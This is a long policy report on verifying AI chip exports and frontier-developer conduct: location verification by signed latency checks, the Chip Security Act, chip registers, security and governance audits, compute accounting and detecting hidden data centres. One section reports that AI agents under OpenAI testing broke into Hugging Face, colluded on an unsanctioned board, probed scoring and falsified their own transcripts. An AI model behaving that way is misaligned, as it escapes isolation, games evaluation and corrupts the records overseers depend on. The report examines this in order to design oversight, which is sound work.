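### Ownership checks, shared records and rewards

Avellar recommends that exporters use specialised software to search company filings for links between their customers and restricted firms. Such a search would easily have found Megaspeed's origins in a Chinese gaming company. Those origins did not prove wrongdoing, however, and Nvidia could lawfully supply a company that rented computing power to Chinese customers. The same search would matter much more under the licensing rule that followed in November 2026.

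Some of Megaspeed's other links would be easier to miss. According to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*, an Alibaba subsidiary had financed Megaspeed through Speedmatrix, which pledged its business as collateral. Alibaba denies that the subsidiary diverted chips. A lender can have great influence over a company without appearing on its list of shareholders, so the search would have to include loans.

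It would also have to include suppliers. Dhar's *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* reports that one company that sold Megaspeed billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips was a subsidiary of a sanctioned Chinese firm. Dhar also reports that every application by Nvidia and AMD to sell certain chips to China described the risk of diversion as low, so these ratings don't help officials decide which sales to investigate.

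Avellar accepts that ownership screening is done before a sale and cannot monitor what happens afterward. Gigabyte plans deeper checks on its buyers' shareholders, but a buyer with ordinary owners could still resell a rack.

Sharing records between governments would do more to curb resale. Malaysia's trade minister has asked Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and its records on them. With a list of serial numbers, Malaysian officials could ask each buyer to show its racks, and customs officers could check exports for the same numbers. Officials, rather than reporters, might then have noticed within months that the Shanghai rack was missing. Buyers would object to revealing their purchases, but the government could keep the list confidential.

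Governments have been slow to share information even when they are on good terms. Singapore says it has repeatedly asked the United States since September 2025 for help getting information from Supermicro, and has received little. The two countries' accounts of earlier contacts also conflict. American officials reportedly told Singapore about their concerns over Megaspeed after the September 2024 visit, while Singapore's home ministry says it first learned of American interest in the company in June 2025. A treaty could set deadlines for answering such requests. It would also need China's help, because the documents that identified the Shanghai rack were filed with Chinese regulators, who have no reason to help enforce American export controls.

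The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate has passed, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would also bar employers from dismissing or harassing staff for lawfully reporting violations.

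Rewards are a sensible way to find diversion that paperwork misses, because warehouse workers, drivers and accountants may see what an inspector doesn't. The Singapore prosecutions began with a tip from someone who wasn't offered such a reward. But the bill would pay rewards only when the government collects a fine, and a foreign shell company may have no money to collect. More tips might not have sped up the Megaspeed case, since BIS was already suspicious in 2024. The Justice Department asked BIS in late 2025 to pause its work on the case, and Bloomberg's sources say BIS has made no progress since. BIS would need enough investigators, and enough freedom to use them, to meet the bill's 60-day deadline.

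## Tracking chips by location: the Chip Security Act

Location verification, a technical check that a chip is where its owner says it is, would leave inspectors and informants with less to find. A computer can repeat the check every hour, whereas an inspector's count starts to go out of date as soon as the inspector leaves. The US Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

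### How a delay becomes a distance

GPS signals often can't get through data-centre walls and are too easy to fake, as AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Most proposals for locating chips instead measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. Brass and Aarne set out this method in 2024 in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. They found it much less precise than GPS but harder to deceive.

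The method relies on a secret key that recent AI chips already contain. With its key, a chip can sign a message, which means attaching a number that others can check but that nobody could calculate without the key. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip answered, and measures how long the answer took. The owner can't prepare an answer in advance, because the random number is different each time.

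Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. Because the message has to go both ways, each millisecond of delay allows for a distance of at most 100 km. Shanghai is about 3,750 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there could not answer a server in Kuala Lumpur in under about 37 milliseconds. If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km of the server and cannot be in Shanghai. Ruling out all of China would require an answer in under 19 milliseconds, because the island of Hainan is only about 1,900 km away. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would cut these time limits by a third.

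A slow response proves much less, because data often takes an indirect route or waits in a queue. A chip in Kuala Lumpur might sometimes take 40 milliseconds to respond, about as long as one in Shanghai. The check can therefore show that a chip is near the server, but never that it is far away. Adding servers in other places narrows the possible area, though *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that sites close to a restricted country's border need unusually high accuracy. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a chip there would have to respond to a local server in under 1.4 milliseconds to show that it was not in China.

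Even a perfect measurement doesn't show what the chip is doing or who is using it. A chip in Johor responds just as quickly when a company in Beijing is renting it. The key must also stay secret, because a signature from a leaked key would no longer prove that the chip itself had responded.

Some chips won't respond because they are in transit, in storage or broken. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, an honest owner of 100,000 chips would take 450 out of service every year. Regulators would need a rule for chips that don't respond, such as a deadline for the owner to present them.

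### Tests on real chips

Researchers have already run a simple version on H100s, using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. This suggests that a working system might need little new equipment.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test of the timing on a rented cloud chip. The measured delays were consistent with the chip's true location and ruled out 9 of 11 false ones around the world, but the chip could have claimed either of the other two without contradiction. One of the 169 measuring points that responded also had the wrong location on file, which made its signal appear to travel faster than light. The researchers could discard that result because it was impossible, but a smaller error might have looked normal. Under a treaty, both sides would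 need to check the locations of the measuring points.

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tried to avoid relying on a secret key. No two chips are exactly alike, and a short program can reveal the differences. The manufacturer would run the program on each chip before sale and record the results as a fingerprint. A server could later have the chip run the program again with a new starting number and compare the result with the fingerprint. Tee and Happel tested 24 Nvidia H200s and matched 98.8% of single runs to the right chip. With two runs per check, they identified the right chip every time.

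Twenty-four chips is a tiny sample for a method meant to distinguish millions. Tee and Happel say they still need to test whether fingerprints stay the same as chips age, warm up or move. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, and the round trip to Shanghai would add only 1.3% to that, so the method can measure distance only if the program's running time is very steady.

Cost is a much smaller problem. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It later estimated a higher cost of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, for 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each. The top figure is about the price of 400 H100s.

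### What Nvidia offers

Nvidia announced its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* described it at the time as optional for customers. A program on the customer's servers collects data about the chips and sends it to an online service that Nvidia runs. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software works with the H100's generation and the two that followed, but it uses cryptography to confirm that the hardware is genuine only on the two newer ones.

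On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require some specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, so that they could show BIS's auditors which chips they had and where. It also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*; by comparison, Megaspeed alone imported about 136,000. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no penalties for customers who ignore it.

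Nvidia had been less encouraging before. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which it is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, recalled Nvidia's staff telling him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Still, Nvidia would find it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible while requiring its customers to use it.

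### What the Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. His original text (U.S. Congress, 2025) would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before they are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. By the same deadline, the department would have to require licence holders to report any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user or had been tampered with.

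The Act would also allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and to make licence holders supply the information. Such a record would be the start of an official chip register.

In a second stage, the Commerce and Defense Departments would have to complete a study within a year of additional protections, including ways to check what chips are doing and to change how illegally acquired chips work. Commerce would then have two years to require any that are suitable. If the bill became law at the end of 2026 with these deadlines, location checks would be due by the end of June 2027 and any additional protections by the end of 2029.

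The final version may be looser. Newsroom America describes a later draft that would accept facility inspections or company statements instead of measuring delays. Companies could then comply largely through the kind of paperwork that failed to stop the Shanghai rack from leaving Malaysia.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, and congressional leaders have since agreed to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported on December 4 that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed the day before. Two related bills are also due to be attached. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict chip sales to China, and the Match Act deals with chipmaking equipment.

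None of this is law yet. Negotiators still have to publish the final text, and both chambers still have to vote on it. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the defence bill the House passed earlier had no comparable provisions on chip exports. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but Defense Daily, a trade publication, has described support for this one as tenuous. Congressional leaders also dropped a different chip measure from the previous year's bill after Nvidia lobbied against it.

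### The arguments over tracking

Supporters mainly argue that tracking would help BIS, a small agency, decide where to look. It can't visit every data centre, but it could investigate the ones whose chips had stopped responding to location checks or responded too slowly. For example, if a server in Malaysia had regularly checked the GB300 rack that ended up in Shanghai, it would have raised an alarm soon after the rack left, and BIS would not have needed a loan document to learn that something was wrong. The bill's sponsors also argue that reliable tracking would let the United States sell more chips to more countries, because it would have less reason to fear diversion.

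Chip makers and their allies object that compulsory tracking could make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns in *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* that flaws in the tracking could compromise the systems that depend on the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that a software update would extend features the chips already have without adding new weaknesses to the hardware. New software can have flaws, but a program that only signs random numbers is far simpler than most data-centre software and needs no access to the customer's data.

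Foreign buyers have more reason to worry about what might come later. Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, and Nvidia answered that they had no "kill switches" or hidden access. Transformer is right that measuring delays requires neither. But the original bill's second stage would require the government to study ways to change how illegally acquired chips function, and foreign buyers might reasonably wonder who would decide which chips had been acquired illegally.

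Such doubts could cost American companies sales, because buyers who distrusted tracked chips might turn to Huawei. Huawei currently makes too few chips to replace Nvidia, so most buyers would probably accept tracking, but a country planning its data centres for the 2030s might still want another supplier. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups called the tracking requirements burdensome and asked Congress to study feasibility before legislating. Beijing has called the plan to put the three bills into the defence package a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

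Better design could partly address the sovereignty objection. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more strongly protected device that could itself measure the delay and prove that it was in a permitted area without revealing where. This would protect the owner's privacy, but whoever defined the permitted area would still have a great deal of power.

### Protection against firms, criminals and states

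How far anyone can trust a chip's location report depends on who has the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of controlling or monitoring AI hardware and distinguishes three kinds of opponent.

| Opponent | Main concern | What protection should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Firms avoiding costs or reports | Interference with software | Cheating costs more than complying |
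| Well-funded criminals and other private groups | Physical attacks on selected chips | Cheating costs more than complying |
| States | Physical attacks by specialist laboratories; compromised design or manufacturing | Interference leaves evidence that inspectors can find |

Existing protections, such as software that the chip accepts only if its maker has signed it, are in principle enough to deal with most firms. They are less suitable for the other two groups because Nvidia designed them for cloud customers who share machines, not for an owner attacking the chip. Ansari therefore expects software-based location checks to be ready soon but thinks versions with strong physical protection still need research.

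For a treaty, Ansari recommends aiming to make tampering detectable, since no chip can be completely secure against a determined state. Similarly, international nuclear inspectors can't physically stop a government from diverting material, but they can make it hard to do so unnoticed. A state's laboratories might defeat the protection on a few chips, but Ansari thinks it implausible that they could do this by hand for thousands.

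A large training run would need thousands of chips. Suppose a country declared a million chips and secretly altered 29,000 of them, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days. Inspectors who examined 100 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip. They would still have to recognise the damage and arrive before the run finished. Under a strict limit like MIRI's, which 290 chips could cross in the same time, inspectors would have to examine more than 10,000 chips for the same chance of picking an altered one.

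Random checks are less useful if someone compromises a chip's design or manufacture, which Ansari considers the more serious threat from states. Every chip in a production run might then have the same hidden flaw, and none would show signs of later tampering. The United States and China would each want to examine the other's chip designs before relying on the chips' signatures, and chip companies would be very reluctant to allow it.

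### From an export rule to a treaty register

The Chip Security Act would apply to chips on their way to or within foreign countries, so it would not cover chips that stay in American data centres. It would also not cover Huawei chips outside American export controls. A treaty would need one register that tracks all these chips from the factory onward. Avellar doubts that every foreign government would help the United States compile even a register of American exports. An international body might get more cooperation, particularly if it kept the entries confidential. Governments would worry about confidentiality because an attacker could use a full list of their data centres to choose targets.

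Measuring delays over the internet would be less useful for a treaty than for export control. The method is suited to detecting that a chip meant to be in Malaysia has gone to China. Under a treaty, a government might move chips from a declared building in Shanghai to a secret one 50 km away, which would add only half a millisecond to the response time, and ordinary network delays could hide the difference. A landmark server inside each declared building could be much more precise, but the other side would have to trust the server, so governments would need to allow foreign equipment into their most sensitive sites.

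A register would also let BIS check chips that cannot respond over a network. Avellar proposes that BIS choose serial numbers at random from the register and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or trade office. Data centres already remove faulty chips, so removing a few more would be a small burden, and BIS could lend replacements.

A few requests can reveal a large diversion. Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's roughly 136,000 chips was about 50,000 short. If those 50,000 had left the region, seven random requests would have had a 96% chance of including at least one. If they were in warehouses, as Nvidia says, Megaspeed could have presented every chip requested. Under a treaty, China would be unlikely to send its chips to an American embassy, so the international body would need its own offices.

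The register would have to cover millions of chips already in use. H100s contain the necessary key, so a software update could add location checks to them, but only if their owners installed it. A treaty could set a date after which any chip that was unregistered and had not responded to a location check would count as undeclared. Owners of older models without a suitable key could register them by serial number and use return requests to prove that they still had them. Buyers of smuggled chips are the least likely to come forward, so the register would list some of those chips only at the last address where they were legally owned.

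## Auditing developers' security and governance

A complete register of chips would show how much computing a developer could do, and good usage records would show how much it did, but neither would show how carefully it worked. Two companies that each trained a model with 10^26 FLOP could have chip records that looked the same, even if one paused at every stage to test for dangerous abilities and the other tested nothing.

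Chip records are also little use against theft, because someone who steals a finished model doesn't need to train one. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte. Two eight-chip H100 servers together have 1.28 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold the model and run it for a few users. Those sixteen chips are the most that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, so a thief could run the model without having to declare the hardware.

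### Two kinds of audit

A security audit checks whether an outsider or a disloyal employee could steal a model's weights. The auditor would review the list of people and programs that can read the weights, the logs of every time the weights were copied, and the vetting of staff who have access. Hired attackers would try to break in over the network. At the data centre, the auditor would inspect the locks, the visitor records and how drives are discarded.

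An auditor can test some protections by measurement, such as a limit on how fast data can leave the system holding the model weights. At one gigabit a second, a thief can copy out a one-terabyte file of weights in a little over two hours. At 10 megabits a second, the copy takes about nine days, which gives the developer's security staff a fair chance of noticing. The auditor should try to exceed the limit, because reading the policy that sets it proves very little. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, describes five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. A treaty would need something near that level, because a government that had agreed not to train a model might try to steal one.

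A governance audit checks whether a company follows sensible risk procedures and whether anyone there can stop a project in practice. The evidence is mostly documents, such as the risk policy, dated test results, and minutes of the meetings where managers decided to continue training or release a model. To see whether a safety officer can use a formal power to halt a training run, the auditor would want to find a time when a test result crossed the company's own danger threshold and trace what people did over the next few days. Safety culture is harder to judge, but auditors can interview staff, run anonymous surveys, and check how managers treated people who raised concerns.

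These audits depend on records that people made at the time of each decision, because a company that already knows how a decision turned out can write a convincing account of it. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that without such records and truly independent verification, oversight begins too late.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of controls and audits. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. An internal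 team should check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

This is a reasonable design, and banks organise their risk controls in much the same way, but nothing obliges the companies to adopt it. In Homeland Security News Wire, *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares the accord with agreements its writer negotiated for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The accord's signatories merely "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers, which commits them to nothing they could breach. They use "will" only where they undertake to meet regularly and discuss standards.

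The criticism is slightly too harsh on the accord's wording. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies also declare that they "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. But the accord sets no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the signatories did not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards the auditors apply.

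The missing standard is probably the more serious gap. The outside auditor would assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do, so a developer could pass with weak controls that worked as designed. The accord also provides for a governance audit but no security audit, since none of the four layers mentions protecting model weights from theft.

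After a meeting on December 3, the White House said that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have board committees review compliance by the same day. These dates make the accord easier to check, because from January anyone can ask each company for its auditor's name. However, the auditors may start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against.

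### What the laws require

Governments have gone further than the accord in making duties binding, but not much further in requiring audits.

| | Who is covered | Outside check | What the public sees | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six signatories | Auditor of the company's own controls; no set frequency | No promise to publish | Voluntary; auditors due by December 31 |
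| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP | Evaluators for each model, with exceptions, at companies that signed the code | Summaries, where needed | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; most duties start at $500 million in revenue | None required | Safety framework; a report on each new model | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | None required | Safety framework | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
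| FRONTIER Act, July version | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, in three tiers | Yearly audit in the middle tier; continuous assessment in the top one | Redacted audit report; a report on each new model | Before Congress |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. They send full reports to the EU's AI Office and publish shorter versions when the risks make this necessary. Meta declined to sign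 the code, but the Act still applies to the company.

Under California's law, a large developer must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it protects its weights and how it uses outside assessors. It can be fined for misleading the public about the framework, but not for having no outside assessors. New York's law is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

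The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would make audits compulsory. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers. Every developer with a model above 10^26 FLOP would publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a yearly independent audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department that could see unredacted records at any time.

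The yearly audit would check whether a company had followed its own published framework, so it would share some of the accord's weakness, although the government would set minimum requirements for the framework. The verification organisation would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough for the model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. The suspension would resemble the pause in the conditional treaty, but would apply only to one country's companies.

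The spending tiers would be a poor fit for a treaty. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which cost $140 million at $2 an hour. A company that spent money only on these runs could complete seven before it needed its first audit.

Trahan published a revised outline on November 19. Kasanmascheff reports that it would lower the top tier's spending threshold to $5 billion and put assessors on site, with access to internal models and staff. If the assessors found a deficiency and the company failed to correct it, Commerce could hold a hearing and then order the company to act. This addresses a complaint from Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers and wanted the government to be able to step in before a catastrophe was imminent. The outline would also generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective, whereas the July version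 would have overridden much of what California and New York require.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* makes a different complaint about the July bill, that it gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. An auditor who sees only what managers provide could badly need such reports. OpenAI has endorsed compulsory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). But the full text of the revised bill had not been released when Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement, and if Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say it is unclear what form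 their AI legislation will take.

### Reconciling declared training with chips and bills

An auditor could test a developer's account of its training by extending Scher and Thiergart's compute accounting from one data centre to the whole company. This method subtracts verified work from the available chip-hours. The best evidence would come from outside the company, so the auditor would write directly to the cloud provider, just as financial auditors often write to a client's bank instead of trusting the client's statements.

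Suppose a developer declares one large training run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, just under a limit of 10^26. The auditor's worksheet might look like this.

| Item | Evidence | H100-hours (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 chips owned all year | Invoices, delivery records, serial numbers | 350 |
| 20,000 chips rented for six months | Bills confirmed by the cloud provider | 88 |
| **Available** | | **438** |
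| Declared training run | Training logs, the finished model | 56 |
| Smaller experiments | Job logs | 100 |
| Serving users | Customer traffic, revenue | 210 |
| Repairs and idle time | Maintenance and electricity records | 40 |
| **Unexplained** | | **32** |

The auditor can also check the declared run against the size of the model and its training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the data. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only those parameters count. A model that uses all of its 500 billion parameters and trains on 27 trillion tokens would need about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which agrees with the declaration. If the model and data accounted for only half the chip-hours logged, the auditor would want to know what the chips did in the other half.

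At 40% of peak speed, the 32 million unexplained chip-hours could have completed about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, which is too little for a second, forbidden run. With 8-bit numbers, they could have completed 9.1 × 10^25. If the auditor had also overestimated the chips needed to serve users by just 5%, the hidden total could have reached 1.2 × 10^26, and the developer would have exceeded the limit without concealing any chips.

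A stricter limit makes this kind of audit almost impossible. To rule out a secret run of 10^24 FLOP at this company, even one using 16-bit numbers, the auditor would have to account for more than 99.8% of the year's chip-hours. No job log is that complete, which helps explain why the MIRI draft puts inspectors inside the data centres.

Auditors of different companies would also have to compare their chip counts. xAI's auditor should subtract the Colossus 1 chips rented to Anthropic, and Anthropic's auditor should add them. If xAI's auditor subtracted them but Anthropic's didn't add them, about 300,000 H100-equivalents would be missing from both counts, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in ten days.

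Nothing in the accord, the two state laws or the published outlines of the FRONTIER Act requires an auditor to make this comparison, but parts of it already exist. Under the EU's Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model reaches 10^25 FLOP or is certain to, and must document the compute used in training. Financial auditors already examine chip purchases and cloud contracts because they are among a developer's largest costs, but they check only the dollar amounts. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have the access to compare the documented compute with the purchases and contracts, and since that Act's tiers depend on spending, someone would have to add up much of the spending anyway.

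### Three outsiders at OpenAI

The most thorough outside scrutiny of a developer so far followed an accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then allowed an investigation by two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

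The three were due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in their data. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. No published law would have entitled them to nearly this much.

The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying more to learn how the automatic scoring worked than to steal the answers. Many had also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained small falsified passages.

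That last result is a concern for verifying training from logs, because agents that can alter a transcript might also alter the job records of a data centre they help to run, without any manager asking them to. An auditor would therefore want at least one measurement that the agents couldn't alter, such as a reading from the building's electricity meter.

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13. The researchers could not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, although METR states that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The researchers could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own staff.

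The researchers had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI models, mostly OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself played a small part in the incident. Commenters on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* pointed out a footnote in which one of these AI analysts had failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers had a second AI analyst review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the action was.

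METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that, while drafting, its staff were conscious that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their judgment calls, though they stand by their conclusions. One commenter on LessWrong argues against calling the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse METR access to future incidents. The comments also include a call for the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have.

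The findings on the agents' behaviour are still credible, partly because they are unflattering to OpenAI. But the exercise was barely a governance audit, since it did not establish who at OpenAI had approved the tests or whether anyone had the authority to stop them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and to judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

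### Who audits, and who pays?

Fathom argues that competing private verifiers would improve their methods faster than legislators could rewrite a law, and that the government could revoke the licence of any verifier that did poor work. But if developers choose their verifiers, competition may also reward lenient ones.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that audits are more honest when the audited company doesn't choose or pay the auditor. Factories there normally did both for their pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the effects of instead assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and spot-checking their work. Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. The November outline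 of the FRONTIER Act moves partly in this direction. Commerce would start assigning assessors once it had licensed enough of them, and until then developers would choose their own, subject to rules on independence.

Government auditors would not depend on fees from the companies they audit, and they can hold security clearances. The United States already has a voluntary scheme, ordered in June 2026, for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Under a treaty, though, a government might be the most lenient auditor, because it would gain from its own companies' violations. It would be harder for a company or its government to influence private auditors if they were paid from a common fund and international staff repeated a random sample of their work.

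States would still have to decide whether to accept each other's audits, and accountancy offers an encouraging precedent. For years China refused to let American regulators inspect the Chinese firms that audit companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges. China agreed to inspections in 2022, and American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong going through audit firms' working papers. A treaty could use a similar arrangement, in which each country's auditors examine its own developers and the other country inspects those auditors. It would need a threat as strong as removal from American exchanges. Cutting off the supply of advanced chips is the obvious candidate, but only while China still needs American ones.

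Auditors' working papers on AI developers would be more sensitive than most company accounts. A full security audit lists a developer's weaknesses, which no one should publish and few governments would give to a rival. The FRONTIER Act would let companies redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but verifiers would see everything. A foreign government would want more than the redacted version, but if it trusted the auditor, it might accept a short certificate stating which tests the auditor ran and which the company failed.

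These measures largely exclude military projects. The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for defence or national security, the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful federal activity, and the White House accord covers only companies. A treaty with the same exemption would leave a large gap, because a military site with 8,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP every year. Governments are very unlikely to let foreign auditors read the risk procedures of a weapons programme, but they might agree to cap the number of chips at each exempt site. Inspectors could check this by counting the chips, without seeing what the chips were computing.

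## Finding a data centre that nobody has declared

Inspectors can count the chips at a military site only if they know the site exists. Suppose a country joins a treaty and declares most of its AI chips, but keeps some running in a building it has told nobody about. The country rents none of these chips out, lets no auditor in, and has cut the chips off from anything that could check their location, so the other parties would have to find the building.

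The chances of finding an undeclared data centre depend mainly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what might reveal a site with 10,000, 1,000 or 100 H100-equivalents. They say less about a site with 100,000, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates how much power one would need.

### What each size looks like from outside

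Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a data centre needs cooling equipment in proportion to its computing power. Much of that equipment has to be outdoors, so analysts can use satellite photographs of it to tell a data centre from a warehouse.

| | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw | 100 to 200 MW | 10 MW | 1 MW | 0.1 MW |
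| Cooling | Cooling towers or chillers on a very large scale | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Air-cooled chillers | Ordinary air-conditioning units |
| Data centres worldwide with at least this much power | Some of those above 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Roughly 1,325 to 30,000 | 10,000 to 30,000 |
| Other users with similar demand | The largest cryptocurrency mines, heavy industry | Cryptocurrency mines, factories, university campuses | Large hospitals, hotels, cold stores | Millions of American businesses |
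| Satellite images | Usually enough, if nobody hides the site | Usually enough, if nobody hides the site | Rarely enough | No use |

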